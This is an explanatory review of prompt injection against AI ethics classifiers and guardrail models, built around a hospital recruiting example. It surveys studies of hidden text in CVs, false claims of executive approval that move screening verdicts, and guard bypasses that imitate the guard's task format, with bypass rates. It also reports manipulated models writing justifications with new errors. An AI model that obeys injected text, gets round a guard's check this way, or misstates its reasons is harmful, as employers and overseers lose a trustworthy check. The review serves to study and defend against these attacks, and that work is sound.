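# Prompt injection against AI ethics classifiers and guardrail models, and what input sanitisation can do about it

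## What is an AI ethics classifier, and why can the text it judges influence it?

An AI ethics classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a description of an action and returns a verdict on whether the action is morally permissible. It is one kind of guardrail model, a model that checks whether a text or an action breaks a policy so that other software can block or allow it. Guardrail models are usually language models, the technology behind chatbots, and are often small. *LPG* (2026), a paper on making guardrail models more efficient, describes the standard type as a lightweight classifier that checks users' requests and a chatbot's replies against a list of harms.

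Developers want to check actions as well as words because language models now work as agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that takes a goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, carries these out with tools such as databases or e-mail, and adjusts its plan based on the results, while people check on it far less often than it acts. An automatic judge can look at every action, including those that no person checks.

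A hospital might use such an agent to recruit nurses. The agent reads each CV and proposes an action, such as inviting the applicant, rejecting them or asking for more documents. For one applicant, it proposes making a job offer without the nursing register check that everyone else goes through. Before the agent can act, an ethics classifier must judge whether the proposal is permissible. The applicant wrote the CV and wants the job, so if the CV's wording reaches the classifier, an interested party can influence the verdict.

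### Three different questions

A guardrail model may have to judge whether a text contains an injection, whether content is harmful, or whether an action is permissible or authorised. A model that does well at one of these tasks can be useless for another.

Injection detectors look for prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes it depart from the task set by its operator, the organisation that configured the system. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares fifteen detectors. Most are small text classifiers, and some can process only 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time. The paper excludes two other detectors because they flagged every harmless sample of software documentation. A detector run on the nurse's CV can report that it contains an order to a machine, but that finding doesn't help decide whether a hospital should skip a register check.

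Content moderation models such as Meta's Llama Guard sort text into categories of harm, such as hate speech. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a checker for agents' tool use, points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that wipes a disk depends on the surrounding text, although the important fact is that nobody can undo the command.

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that actions need a different kind of test from content. The harm in content depends only on the output, so a piece of disinformation does the same damage whoever asked for it. The harm in an action depends on whether it exercises authority that the user did not grant. The command to delete an account is the same string whether the request came from the user or from a stranger's document, so a model cannot tell from the string alone whether the user authorised the deletion. Li and Zhao conclude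 that developers cannot train action safety into a model, and that a mechanism outside the model has to compare each action with the authority granted. Their argument assumes that the model never sees what the user authorised. It therefore does not apply to a classifier that receives this information as part of its input, provided that the information comes from the operator and not from an agent that has just read the CV.

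"Authorised" and "permissible" also mean different things. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats authorisation as the question of whether policy, scope, delegation, consent or entitlement allows a requested action. Ordinary software can settle much of that question from a table of rights. But a hospital may authorise its agent to reject applicants, and the agent may then reject one for having red hair. Catching that takes moral judgement about an open-ended description, which is the reason for using a language model, but using one also exposes the classifier to prompt injection.

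Products often bundle several checks. *guardscope* (2026) gives the example of LlamaFirewall, which combines a detector for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), a comparison of the agent's behaviour with its stated goal, and a scan of the code the agent writes. Saying that a system "has guardrails" therefore doesn't specify which of these checks it runs.

### From ETHICS and Delphi to written policies

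Early work on ethics classifiers tried to teach models moral judgement from examples. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, virtue, duty, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowdworkers wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the team discarded those on which people disagreed. In one task, the model judges whether a given reason justifies treating somebody differently. The paper gives the example of a hiring algorithm, which should ignore red hair. The best model averaged 71.0% on the standard test and 47.9% on a harder one from which the team had filtered out superficial cues, compared with 24.2% for guessing.

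Those scores are six years old and are no guide to present models. The design has lasted better, including its explicit assumption that the scenario's text contains everything relevant to the verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that wording mattered where it should not. A model they trained to score how pleasant a situation is gave 0.2 to a half-full cup and −1.7 to a half-empty one.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took the approach further with Delphi, described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations, and put a demonstration online that drew over four million queries. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8%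 of unseen examples, against 79.5% for GPT-4 with no examples in its prompt. The labels came mainly from educated white Americans.

Delphi was good at adjusting its verdicts to context. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On a set of 259 situations that Jiang and colleagues wrote to test this, added context always shifted Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5% of cases. A moral judge needs this sensitivity, but it also means that adding a clause can make the verdict more favourable. Users of the demonstration found queries that Delphi judged wrongly, including some that attached a benefit to a mass atrocity. The team collected human judgements on a selection of the failed queries and trained a second version of Delphi on those judgements.

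Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected to training models to make ethical judgments and called any such model unsafe at any accuracy. Much of their case is that these models lack legitimacy, because ethics comes out of debate and an average of opinions cannot replace it. They also object that Delphi judges a snippet of text that stands in for the situation, with no other context, when it may be impossible to determine in advance which context a moral decision requires. This matters for hostile documents because whoever writes the snippet controls what information the model has about the situation.

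Most current guardrail models are trained on a fixed list of harms, but a newer type takes a written policy as part of its input. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents guards that judge text against rules the user supplies, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works on the same principle. An operator can change the policy without retraining the model, so the hospital could write its own rules on fair recruitment and have an ethics classifier the same afternoon.

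*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply written policies. It gave ten general-purpose models and five policy-reading guards 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of rising difficulty, and asked which rules the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the fifteen, identified exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. Exact match is a harsh measure, because the policies average about twenty rules and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Software that only blocks or passes text may only need to detect that some rule applies. The drop caused by exceptions still matters, because exceptions depend on facts. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user's looming deadline triggers an exception that waives the basic rule, and a false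 statement about a deadline could do the same.

### Why the model cannot tell evidence from orders

To get a verdict, software assembles a prompt. It joins the operator's instructions, the policy and the material to judge into one sequence of tokens. The model then computes how probable each possible next token is. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard whose output is either "safe" or "unsafe", with a confidence score that comes from the probability of the first token. In symbols, such a guard's score for "unsafe" is

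*p* = P("unsafe" | instructions, policy, document).

The classifier's score *p* is conditioned on both the instructions and the document, so any token in the document can change it. The operator mostly wants this, since a classifier that ignored the document would be useless. But nothing in the computation separates evidence to be judged from instructions to be followed. Chat systems label which parts of a prompt come from the operator, a user or a tool, but those labels are also tokens. Models learn to respect them in training, and can fail to do so. Syed and colleagues similarly report that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

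Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the user types the injected text. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, whose author doesn't need to use the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of indirect injection in which a candidate hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's tool will score.

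The post's title refers to an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and in the 1990s people noticed that a program which pastes a visitor's input into a query lets the visitor write part of the query. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder, in effect "find the applicant whose name is ___", and sends the name separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it handles the name, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name to look for.

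Language models have no such placeholder. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's words, mark the document as data, or run a detector over it first, but in David C's view all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks. An ethics classifier fits this description well because it has the power to approve.

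The comparison with SQL covers only one of the two ways that text in a CV can influence the model. Instruction injection gives the model an instruction about what to do or conclude. Data injection instead supplies false or hidden information for the model to weigh, such as a statement that the nursing regulator has already confirmed a registration. A parameterised query stops a visitor from rewriting the command but not from entering a false date of birth. Similarly, even a language model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to decide whether to believe the statement about the registration. Moral verdicts depend on such facts, as the example of the bear and the child shows, so an ethics classifier is probably more exposed to data injection than a model that looks for forbidden words.

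### Measuring the errors

A classifier that returns a score needs a threshold, the score above which software blocks the item. Administrators can set the guard in *OpenGuardrails* to high, medium or low sensitivity, and at high sensitivity a weaker "unsafe" signal is enough to block an item. Lowering the threshold means fewer harmful items get through but more harmless ones are blocked, and raising it does the reverse.

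Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 proposed actions, 100 harmful and 900 harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks 90 of the harmful actions and 45 of the harmless ones. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. At a threshold of 0.3, it might miss 4 harmful actions and block 108 harmless ones, giving a false negative rate of 4% and a false positive rate of 12%.

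These rates come from items that nobody has tampered with. Testers measure resistance to tampering with the bypass rate, which is the share of normally flagged items that a guardrail model clears once somebody has added text to them. If a tester adds text to the 90 harmful actions that the classifier blocked at 0.5, and 27 of them now pass, the bypass rate is 30%. If the 10 it missed before still get through, 37 of the 100 harmful actions now pass, while an operator who had tested only unaltered items would expect 10.

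### How the CV reaches the classifier

The hospital's classifier may receive the CV directly as part of its input. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes such a guard for agents that browse the web. At each step, the guard receives the same screenshots and page code as the agent and returns a yes or no on the agent's proposed action. If the answer is no, only a human can let the action through. It makes sense to give the guard the page, since an injection would be there, but doing so lets the page's author address the guard as well as the agent.

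The CV can also influence the classifier through the agent, even if the hospital withholds the document and shows the classifier only the proposed action with the agent's summary and reasons. If the CV falsely claims that the regulator has confirmed the registration, the agent may report that the check is unnecessary because the registration is in order. The classifier then receives the applicant's claim in neutral prose, with no sign of who first made it, which is in some ways worse than receiving it in a recognisable CV.

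The defences act at different points along these routes. Input sanitisation removes, rewrites or marks suspect content before the classifier reads it. Hardening trains the classifier or formats its prompt so that the text it judges influences its verdict less. An isolated classifier is a separate model that judges an action without reading the untrusted content behind it. This blocks direct injection, but an attack may still reach the classifier through the agent's summary. Any of these defences can look strong against attacks that predate it, so a more demanding test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

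Few studies have directly tested ethics classifiers against injected documents. The closest is probably *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which placed short, emotionally coloured but irrelevant passages before moral scenarios, including some from Delphi's Norm Bank. The passages shifted verdicts, in some cases by 30% or more. They weren't written to win a verdict, so the result is evidence of instability but doesn't show how far a determined applicant could get. The rest of the evidence comes from related fields. In research on CV screening, the author of the text has a stake in the result, but the model rates a candidate rather than judging an action. Tests of guardrail models involve hostile text and a real decision to block or pass it, but that decision is mostly about harmful content.

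## How common is hidden text in CVs, and does it change what a model decides?

Job applications provide the first large count of how often people hide text in real documents for software to read. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for text that a program can extract but a person cannot see. About 1% of the CVs contained some, and in more than 90% of those the hidden text gave no instructions. The study did not measure whether the attempts worked, so the evidence on their effect comes mostly from laboratory experiments.

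### One CV in a hundred

hireEZ supplied a recent set of 83,277 CVs, which passed through its applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and a long-run set of 113,405. The long-run set came from several employers' applicant tracking systems, the software that stores and sorts applications, and runs from July 2019 to December 2025. The detector flagged 993 CVs in the recent set (1.19%) and 1,037 in the long-run set (0.91%), or 2,030 altogether.

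Zhang and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because the detector may have missed cases, but it also raised false alarms. From manual checks, they estimate that about 14% of flagged CVs contained no hidden text, typically because the detector had picked up design elements or template leftovers. They also inspected 100 CVs that two separate detectors had passed and found nothing hidden. That result is still compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of passed CVs, which is higher than the measured rate. One per cent is a reasonable working figure, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise one.

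Industry estimates vary more widely. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles some 300 million applications a year, also put the figure at 1% for the first half of 2025, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report. In the same report, the staffing company ManpowerGroup put it at roughly 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, or about 100,000 a year. The company's Max Leaming told The Independent that the share across all its CVs was probably a single-digit percentage. Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude text that was hidden by accident, which may explain part of the gap.

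The rate has changed less than some of the publicity suggests. In the long-run set, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the recent set, it fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they have no data on motives.

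The number of such CVs still grew, because the number of applications rose faster than the rate fell. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, whose researchers took part in the study, reports a sevenfold increase between July 2024 and November 2025. If the rate fell by a third over that time, there were roughly ten times as many applications. The increase means more work for whoever has to catch these CVs, but it isn't evidence that applicants have become more inclined to hide text.

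Hidden text appears in CVs across professions. Technology workers account for the most cases, mainly because so many of them apply, and their rate is close to the average. People with master's degrees had slightly higher rates than those with bachelor's degrees in both sets. People with doctorates had the lowest, at just under 0.6%, although that figure is based on only twelve CVs.

### Instructions are rare

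Data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged CVs in the recent set and 95.7% in the long-run set. The hidden text was most often a list of skills. Other applicants hid descriptions of work experience, professional certificates, or requirements copied from the job advertisement.

The remaining 9.5% and 4.3% contained instruction injection. Those shares of the 2,030 flagged CVs come to about 140 with hidden instructions, or roughly one in every 1,400 CVs examined. Kingery's article describes the full 1% as containing concealed instructions, which overstates the rate more than tenfold. All the instructions were in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues found none of the gibberish-like, machine-generated strings that academic attacks often use.

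They offer two explanations for the preference for data. Screening software often sorts a CV into fields such as skills and education before scoring it, which may drop a stray instruction but keep an extra skill. Extra qualifications can also help under almost any screening method, whereas an instruction works only on a system that will follow it. The higher share of instructions in the recent set may mean that instructions are becoming more common, but the CVs in the two sets also came from different sources.

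### Do hidden keywords count as prompt injection?

Applicants were hiding keywords long before employers used language models. RecruitingDaily, citing the Washington Post, traces white-on-white text back decades to the rise of online job boards, and Fortune (2024) describes it as an old trick that resurfaced with AI screening. The long-run hireEZ set already contained hidden skills and experience in 2019, when applicants were targeting software that counted matching words, and its rate of hidden text in late 2025 was within the range of those earlier years.

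On a strict definition, most of what Zhang and colleagues found isn't prompt injection. In David C's CV example, the model executes the applicant's data as an instruction. When a CV contains a hidden list of programming languages, the model still follows its original instruction to score the candidate's skills, but it uses evidence that the recruiter can't see.

There is also a case for the broader definition. A definition that separates instructions from data relies on a distinction that, as David C argues, the model itself does not make. An employer presumably wants a judgement of the CV that its recruiters would read, and a model that scores a different text is not doing that task. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a 2025 workshop paper from the job site Indeed, Akdemir and Levy treat concealment as one sign that an applicant has crossed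 an ethical line. They accept open requests for fair treatment that both people and models can read.

It is most useful to count hidden keywords as data injection and report them separately from instructions. That category still covers very different conduct. The hidden text may be true, and the hireEZ researchers did not try to verify anyone's qualifications. Some applicants may not know the text is there, because they used a template or tool that added it. A lie in visible text is not counted, although a model may give it just as much weight.

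### Stories from the job market

The hireEZ CVs came without hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues did not test live screening systems because doing so might harm applicants. The remaining real-world evidence is anecdotal. The Star describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. The prompts may not explain the difference, because she sent the second batch later and perhaps to different employers. Newspapers are also less likely to report on applicants for whom the trick did nothing. The same article describes a recruiter who catches applicants using hidden prompts almost every week and rejects them.

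Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say that hidden text does not influence hiring software. Fortune reported that an executive at ManpowerGroup thought white text might account for 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected CVs. The experiments show that both views can be right, depending on the model and what the text contains.

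### Moving up a ranking

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 an advertisement for an IT support job and ten synthetic CVs, and had each model rank the candidates from 1 (best) to 10. They shuffled the CVs in every round. Then they added to one CV a sentence that either praised the candidate or ordered the model to prefer that candidate to all others. Neither version added a qualification. The models received plain text, so it made no difference whether a person could have seen the addition.

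For each altered CV, the rank gain in a round is

Δ = (rank without the added text) − (rank with it).

The success rate is the share of rounds in which Δ is greater than zero. In some tests all ten candidates had five years' experience. In others, five candidates had five years and five had ten. Each cell below gives the average gain in places over 100 rounds, followed by the success rate.

| Altered CV | Model | Praise | Order |
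|---|---|---|---|
| Any, in a pool of equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.16 (86.2%) | 4.09 (85.4%) |
| Any, in a pool of equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 (7.4%) | 2.36 (59.7%) |
| Ten years, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.46 (59.2%) | 1.96 (79.0%) |
| Ten years, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 (13.6%) | 1.03 (49.0%) |
| Five years, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.04 (41.0%) | 6.50 (93.2%) |
| Five years, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | −0.04 (6.8%) | 2.64 (45.6%) |

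In a pool of equal candidates, the average starting rank is 5.5, so moving every altered CV to first place would give the largest possible average gain, 4.5 places. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to that when the added text only praised the candidate. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but often followed an instruction.

The mixed pool is more worrying for employers. Five candidates out of ten cannot have an average rank worse than 8, so the average gain of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 put the less experienced candidates at an average rank of 1.5 or better. One inserted instruction therefore usually lifted a candidate above people with twice the experience. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates this result but is fair for some of the others.

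The experiment used one job and a single template, with years of experience as a proxy for quality. Real CVs differ in many more ways, which could make an inserted sentence matter less or more.

### When several applicants do it

Baxi and colleagues also altered several CVs in the same pool. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equally matched candidates, the gain from altering a CV shrank steadily as the share of altered CVs rose, and the success rate approached zero when that share reached about 80%. GPT-4o-mini followed the same pattern when the text was an instruction.

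Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this. Suppose a model gives way completely and puts all *k* altered CVs at the top of a pool of ten, in random order. Their average rank is (*k* + 1)/2, so their average gain is

5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2.

An applicant who inserts hidden text gains an average of 4.5 places when only one of the ten applicants does it, 2.5 when five do, and none when all ten do, even though the model follows every insertion. Baxi and colleagues describe screening as more resilient when manipulation is widespread, but this is true only in the sense that cheating stops helping the applicants who do it. When five applicants alter their CVs, the five honest ones drop from an average rank of 5.5 to 8.

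Crowding of this kind is also unlikely at present. If 1% of applicants hide text independently of one another, a pool of ten will contain two or more such CVs only about 0.4% of the time. In a small pool, an applicant who hides text will therefore usually be the only one, which is the situation where the measured gains were largest.

### Changing a verdict on one candidate

When a model ranks ten similar candidates, a slight change in how it rates one of them can move that candidate several places. Separate verdicts are closer to what an ethics classifier produces, and *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested these. Nine models labelled 150 pairings of a job and a candidate as no match, potential match or strong match. Some models ran at two levels of reasoning effort, which made twelve configurations. An insertion succeeded if the label went up.

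Hidden keywords were usually the weakest of the four kinds of text tested. In ten of the twelve configurations, they succeeded between 6.6% and 22.5% of the time. Some of those successes may be chance, because the models ran at their default settings, under which answers can vary from run to run. Invented work experience did better than a direct instruction in ten configurations. Text that changed the job's requirements usually did best, with success rates from 33.0% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 99.5% on GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting. However, this text also included instructions about the verdict, so the changed requirements may not explain all of its success.

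Together with the hireEZ data, these results suggest that most applicants who hide text use a method that works poorly on language models. A hidden list of skills is the most common form in real CVs and among the least effective in the tests. It is probably a habit left over from keyword-matching software, which many employers may still use.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were exceptions to this pattern when set to minimal reasoning, raising the label more than 80% of the time for every kind of text. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini's rate fell from about 95% to about 20%. An operator who lowers the reasoning setting to save money could therefore leave a fairly resistant model nearly defenceless.

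Mu and colleagues also looked at candidates whom people had clearly rejected. Three annotators with hiring experience judged 61 pairings and unanimously rejected 19. Without insertions, the models rated 5.3% of these 19 as potential or strong matches. Insertions raised the rating in 42.2% of cases, averaged over all models and kinds of text. The sample is small, but it shows that inserted text doesn't only tip borderline cases.

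### Claims of authority

Akdemir and Levy tested a narrower task, in which a model scores from 0 to 4 how well a CV supports each of an employer's criteria, with 0 meaning no evidence. They ran 1,200 experiments, one for each combination of five OpenAI models, ten inserted texts and 24 prompt setups, most of which included some defence. Each experiment used the same 50 job-applicant pairs, which had 485 criteria in total. They counted an insertion as successful if it caused a statistically significant drop in the share of zeros, so the success rates that follow are shares of experiments, not of CVs.

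The rate varied widely by model. It was 0.8% for o4-mini, 9.6% for gpt-4.1, 20.8% for o3-mini, 48.7% for gpt-4.1-nano and 52.1% for gpt-4.1-mini. It also varied by text. A false claim of approval by a senior executive succeeded in 46.7% of experiments, more than any other text, while a bare instruction to disregard the task succeeded in 16.7%. Appeals to sympathy mostly did worse than claims of authority, and an appeal based on the candidate's charity work had the lowest rate, at 8.3%. A text that presented a low mark as morally wrong succeeded in 22.5%. These differences are large, but the ten texts differed in length and wording as well as in theme, so the figures can't isolate the effect of authority.

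A model may struggle with authority because it receives both the employer's rules and the applicant's claims as prose. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) distinguish between interpreting evidence and changing a rule. An employer can let a model interpret whether an unusual career satisfies a requirement, but may give only certain people the authority to waive that requirement. An applicant can't make either decision, but can write as though someone else already had.

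Their audit covers 14 jobs in India, 210 synthetic CVs and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B). They embedded three kinds of manipulation in the CVs. One ordered the outcome directly, another claimed that somebody with authority had granted an exception, and the third lowered the standard of evidence for meeting a requirement. The third is the subtlest, since a model that accepts the lower standard can still apply it carefully.

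With no protection, three of the four models frequently complied with the hidden instructions. Roy and colleagues report that warnings and marking the CV's text cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but results differed greatly between models. With a warning alone, no attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded, while Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying even when the text was also marked.

The audit also tested requests from inside the company. When staff who had no right to waive a requirement asked for a waiver, the models complied 65% of the time if the prompt did not state who could change what. Adding explicit permission rules cut this to 6%, and also marking the request cut it to about 1%. Under the strictest set-up, three of the four models still followed every request from an authorised person. This matters because a model that refused all exceptions, including legitimate ones, could also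 score perfectly on resistance.

When a manipulation succeeded, it also tended to introduce errors into the model's explanation. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 comparisons in which the model's ordinary decision went against what the manipulator wanted. The decision flipped in 93 of them, and in all 93 the stated justification contained a new error, such as listing an unmet requirement as met. The same happened in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision didn't change. Someone who checked the reasons against the CV could catch many of these errors, but someone who read only the explanation might find it convincing.

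### From hiring to permissibility

The success rates from these experiments don't apply directly to an ethics classifier, because several of the models are old and the results vary too widely between models for an average to mean much. The weakness of small models is still relevant, since guardrail models are often small. The 1% prevalence is specific to job applicants, who have a strong motive and can find tutorials on social media. Tianlong Chen, one of the hireEZ researchers, told Kingery that any AI system making a "go" or "no-go" decision is at risk, and mentioned visa applications. That extrapolation is plausible but so far untested.

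The crowding effect does not carry over to verdicts on separate actions, because applicants are not competing for places in a ranking. If ten applicants each get a hospital's classifier to label their registration check unnecessary, all ten skip the check. At the rates in the hireEZ data, 2,000 applications would include about 20 with hidden text and one or two with hidden instructions.

A yes-or-no verdict is also less sensitive than a score. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each CV, the average score Nemotron-3-Ultra gave fell for all 14 jobs, but its shortlisting rate fell for only two. A binary classifier's verdict might likewise stay the same under a small influence that would have changed a ranking, but for the same reason the classifier could fail to detect a missing safeguard.

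Praise should matter less to an ethics classifier than to a recruiter's model, because a nurse's excellence has little bearing on whether a hospital may skip the register check. A false statement that the director of nursing has approved the exception matters to both, because it makes the candidate look better in a ranking and may make the action seem permissible in a moral judgement. False claims of consent work the same way. Passing an applicant's health record to a third party may be acceptable if the applicant agreed and a serious wrong otherwise, so a classifier has to take statements about consent into account. But it cannot tell from a document's wording whether the person named in it gave permission.

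## Do guardrail models give way to text inside what they judge?

Guardrail models often change their verdicts because of text inside what they judge. In the most direct test so far, plain orders rarely had this effect, but text that imitated the format of the guard's own task usually did. Documents with no hostile purpose also change some verdicts. Almost all of this evidence comes from models that screen for harmful content or fraud, so it applies to ethics classifiers only by analogy.

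### What developers have said

When Meta released the first Llama Guard, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Llama Guard* that prompt injection might change what the model does or get around it, because it is a language model. They reported no measurement of this. The outside testers they hired examined what the model might write if somebody used it for something other than classification.

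OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two sizes of its policy-reading guard. In one test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and a user's message tries to make the model say it anyway. The 20-billion-parameter guard scored 0.512, where higher is better, and the 120-billion-parameter guard scored 0.728. The general-purpose models OpenAI trained them from scored 0.639 and 0.780, respectively. Training a model to classify seems to have reduced its resistance somewhat, and OpenAI says more research is needed to explain this.

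These scores come from a chat setting, so they don't measure how often text in a document changes a guard's verdict. OpenAI considers this resistance less important for the guards than for its chat models, because it doesn't recommend letting end users talk to the guards. That reasoning is sound for a guard that reads only text from trusted staff, but most guards have to read text from strangers, even if the strangers never see the guard's reply.

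### Plain orders and imitations of the task

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) tests whether added text can make guards approve harmful requests. Kanwat, an independent researcher, ran each guard on harmful requests from six public datasets, then added text to the ones it flagged and measured how often the guard approved them (the bypass rate). The added text left each request complete and readable, so in every bypass the guard approved input that still contained the harmful request.

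The five guards were Mistral AI's Shieldstral, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. They range from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Some of the added texts were direct orders to the guard. Others imitated the format in which the guard receives its task and included a harmless passage to judge. As controls, Kanwat added harmless text that did neither.

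Kanwat tried 52 families of imitation on each guard. Picking the best of 52 after seeing the results overstates how well the attack works, so Kanwat also reported one imitation per guard chosen before the test. The table gives the share of harmful items that each guard missed with nothing added, followed by bypass rates.

| Guard | Missed with nothing added | Strongest plain order | Imitation fixed beforehand | Best of 52 imitations |
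|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 7.0% | 71.7% | 99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 2.9% | 100% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 20.2% | 73.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 0.7% | 81.7% | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 6.2% | 71.7% | 100% |

On four of the five guards, no plain order cleared more than 7% of flagged items. On ShieldGemma, the best order cleared 20.2%, although Kanwat had predicted that orders would clear at most 10% on every guard. The imitation chosen beforehand cleared at least 71.7% on all five guards, and the best imitation cleared at least 93.4%.

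On Llama Guard 3, 44 of the 52 families cleared more than half of the flagged items, while on Qwen3Guard only 8 did. This difference matters against a careless attacker, but much less against one who can try many variants.

The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is the most discouraging for system designers. Its operator puts the policy in the system message, which OpenAI trained the model to rank above anything a user writes. A developer might choose this arrangement to stop untrusted text from passing as part of the task, but the fixed imitation still got 71.7% of flagged items cleared.

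The total that gets through includes the harmful items a guard misses even without an attack. Shieldstral missed 300 of 600 harmful items with nothing added. If those still get through, and the fixed imitation clears 71.7% of the other 300, about 515 pass in total, or 86%. The same calculation gives 84% for both Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, 93% for ShieldGemma and 100% for Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard was by far the best of the five at catching unaltered items, but under attack it let through about the same share as guards that had missed half of the unaltered items.

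Keeping the policy secret gave Shieldstral no protection in Kanwat's tests. Rewording it helped little, and the median bypass rate across eight phrasings was 99%. However, these tests used a smaller set of requests that the guard flagged with high confidence, and the attack succeeded more often on these than on the main benchmark.

### Does the guard judge the wrong text?

Kanwat argues that an imitation makes the guard judge the wrong text. The guard returns a correct verdict on the harmless passage inside the imitation, rather than deciding that the harmful request is acceptable.

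This explanation and persuasion lead to different predictions in two cases. The first is an order to disregard the request. If the guard could be persuaded, the order should work at least sometimes, and adding it to an imitation should help. Kanwat tested this on Shieldstral with 75 flagged requests, using a protocol fixed in advance. None of the requests got past the guard with the order alone or with harmless filler. All 75 did with the imitation, and the median score for "unsafe" fell from 0.986 to 0.016. Adding the order to the imitation lowered the bypass rate from 100% to 92%.

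If the explanation is right, the verdict should also depend on how harmful the passage in the imitation is. In a test with 39 requests, an imitation with a harmless passage cleared all of them, one with a borderline passage cleared 33%, and one with a harmful passage cleared none. Kanwat then repeated the comparison with 40 passages and 150 requests. The rank correlation between a passage's own score and its bypass rate was −0.84 (95% interval −0.93 to −0.67), where −1 would mean that a more harmful passage always cleared fewer requests.

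The borderline passage also shows that the explanation is incomplete, even for Shieldstral. The guard scored that passage at only 0.03 when it appeared alone, so if it had judged only the passage, it should have scored the whole input at about 0.03 too. The median score was 0.71, so the original request must still have contributed to the verdict. Kanwat accepts that the guard doesn't switch completely from judging one text to judging the other.

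The comparison of three passages was not part of the advance protocol. Kanwat had planned such a test, but the passage chosen as "harmful" turned out to be the borderline one. Kanwat also tried activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which ones determine the output. This did not locate a mechanism, and Kanwat treats the result as uninformative.

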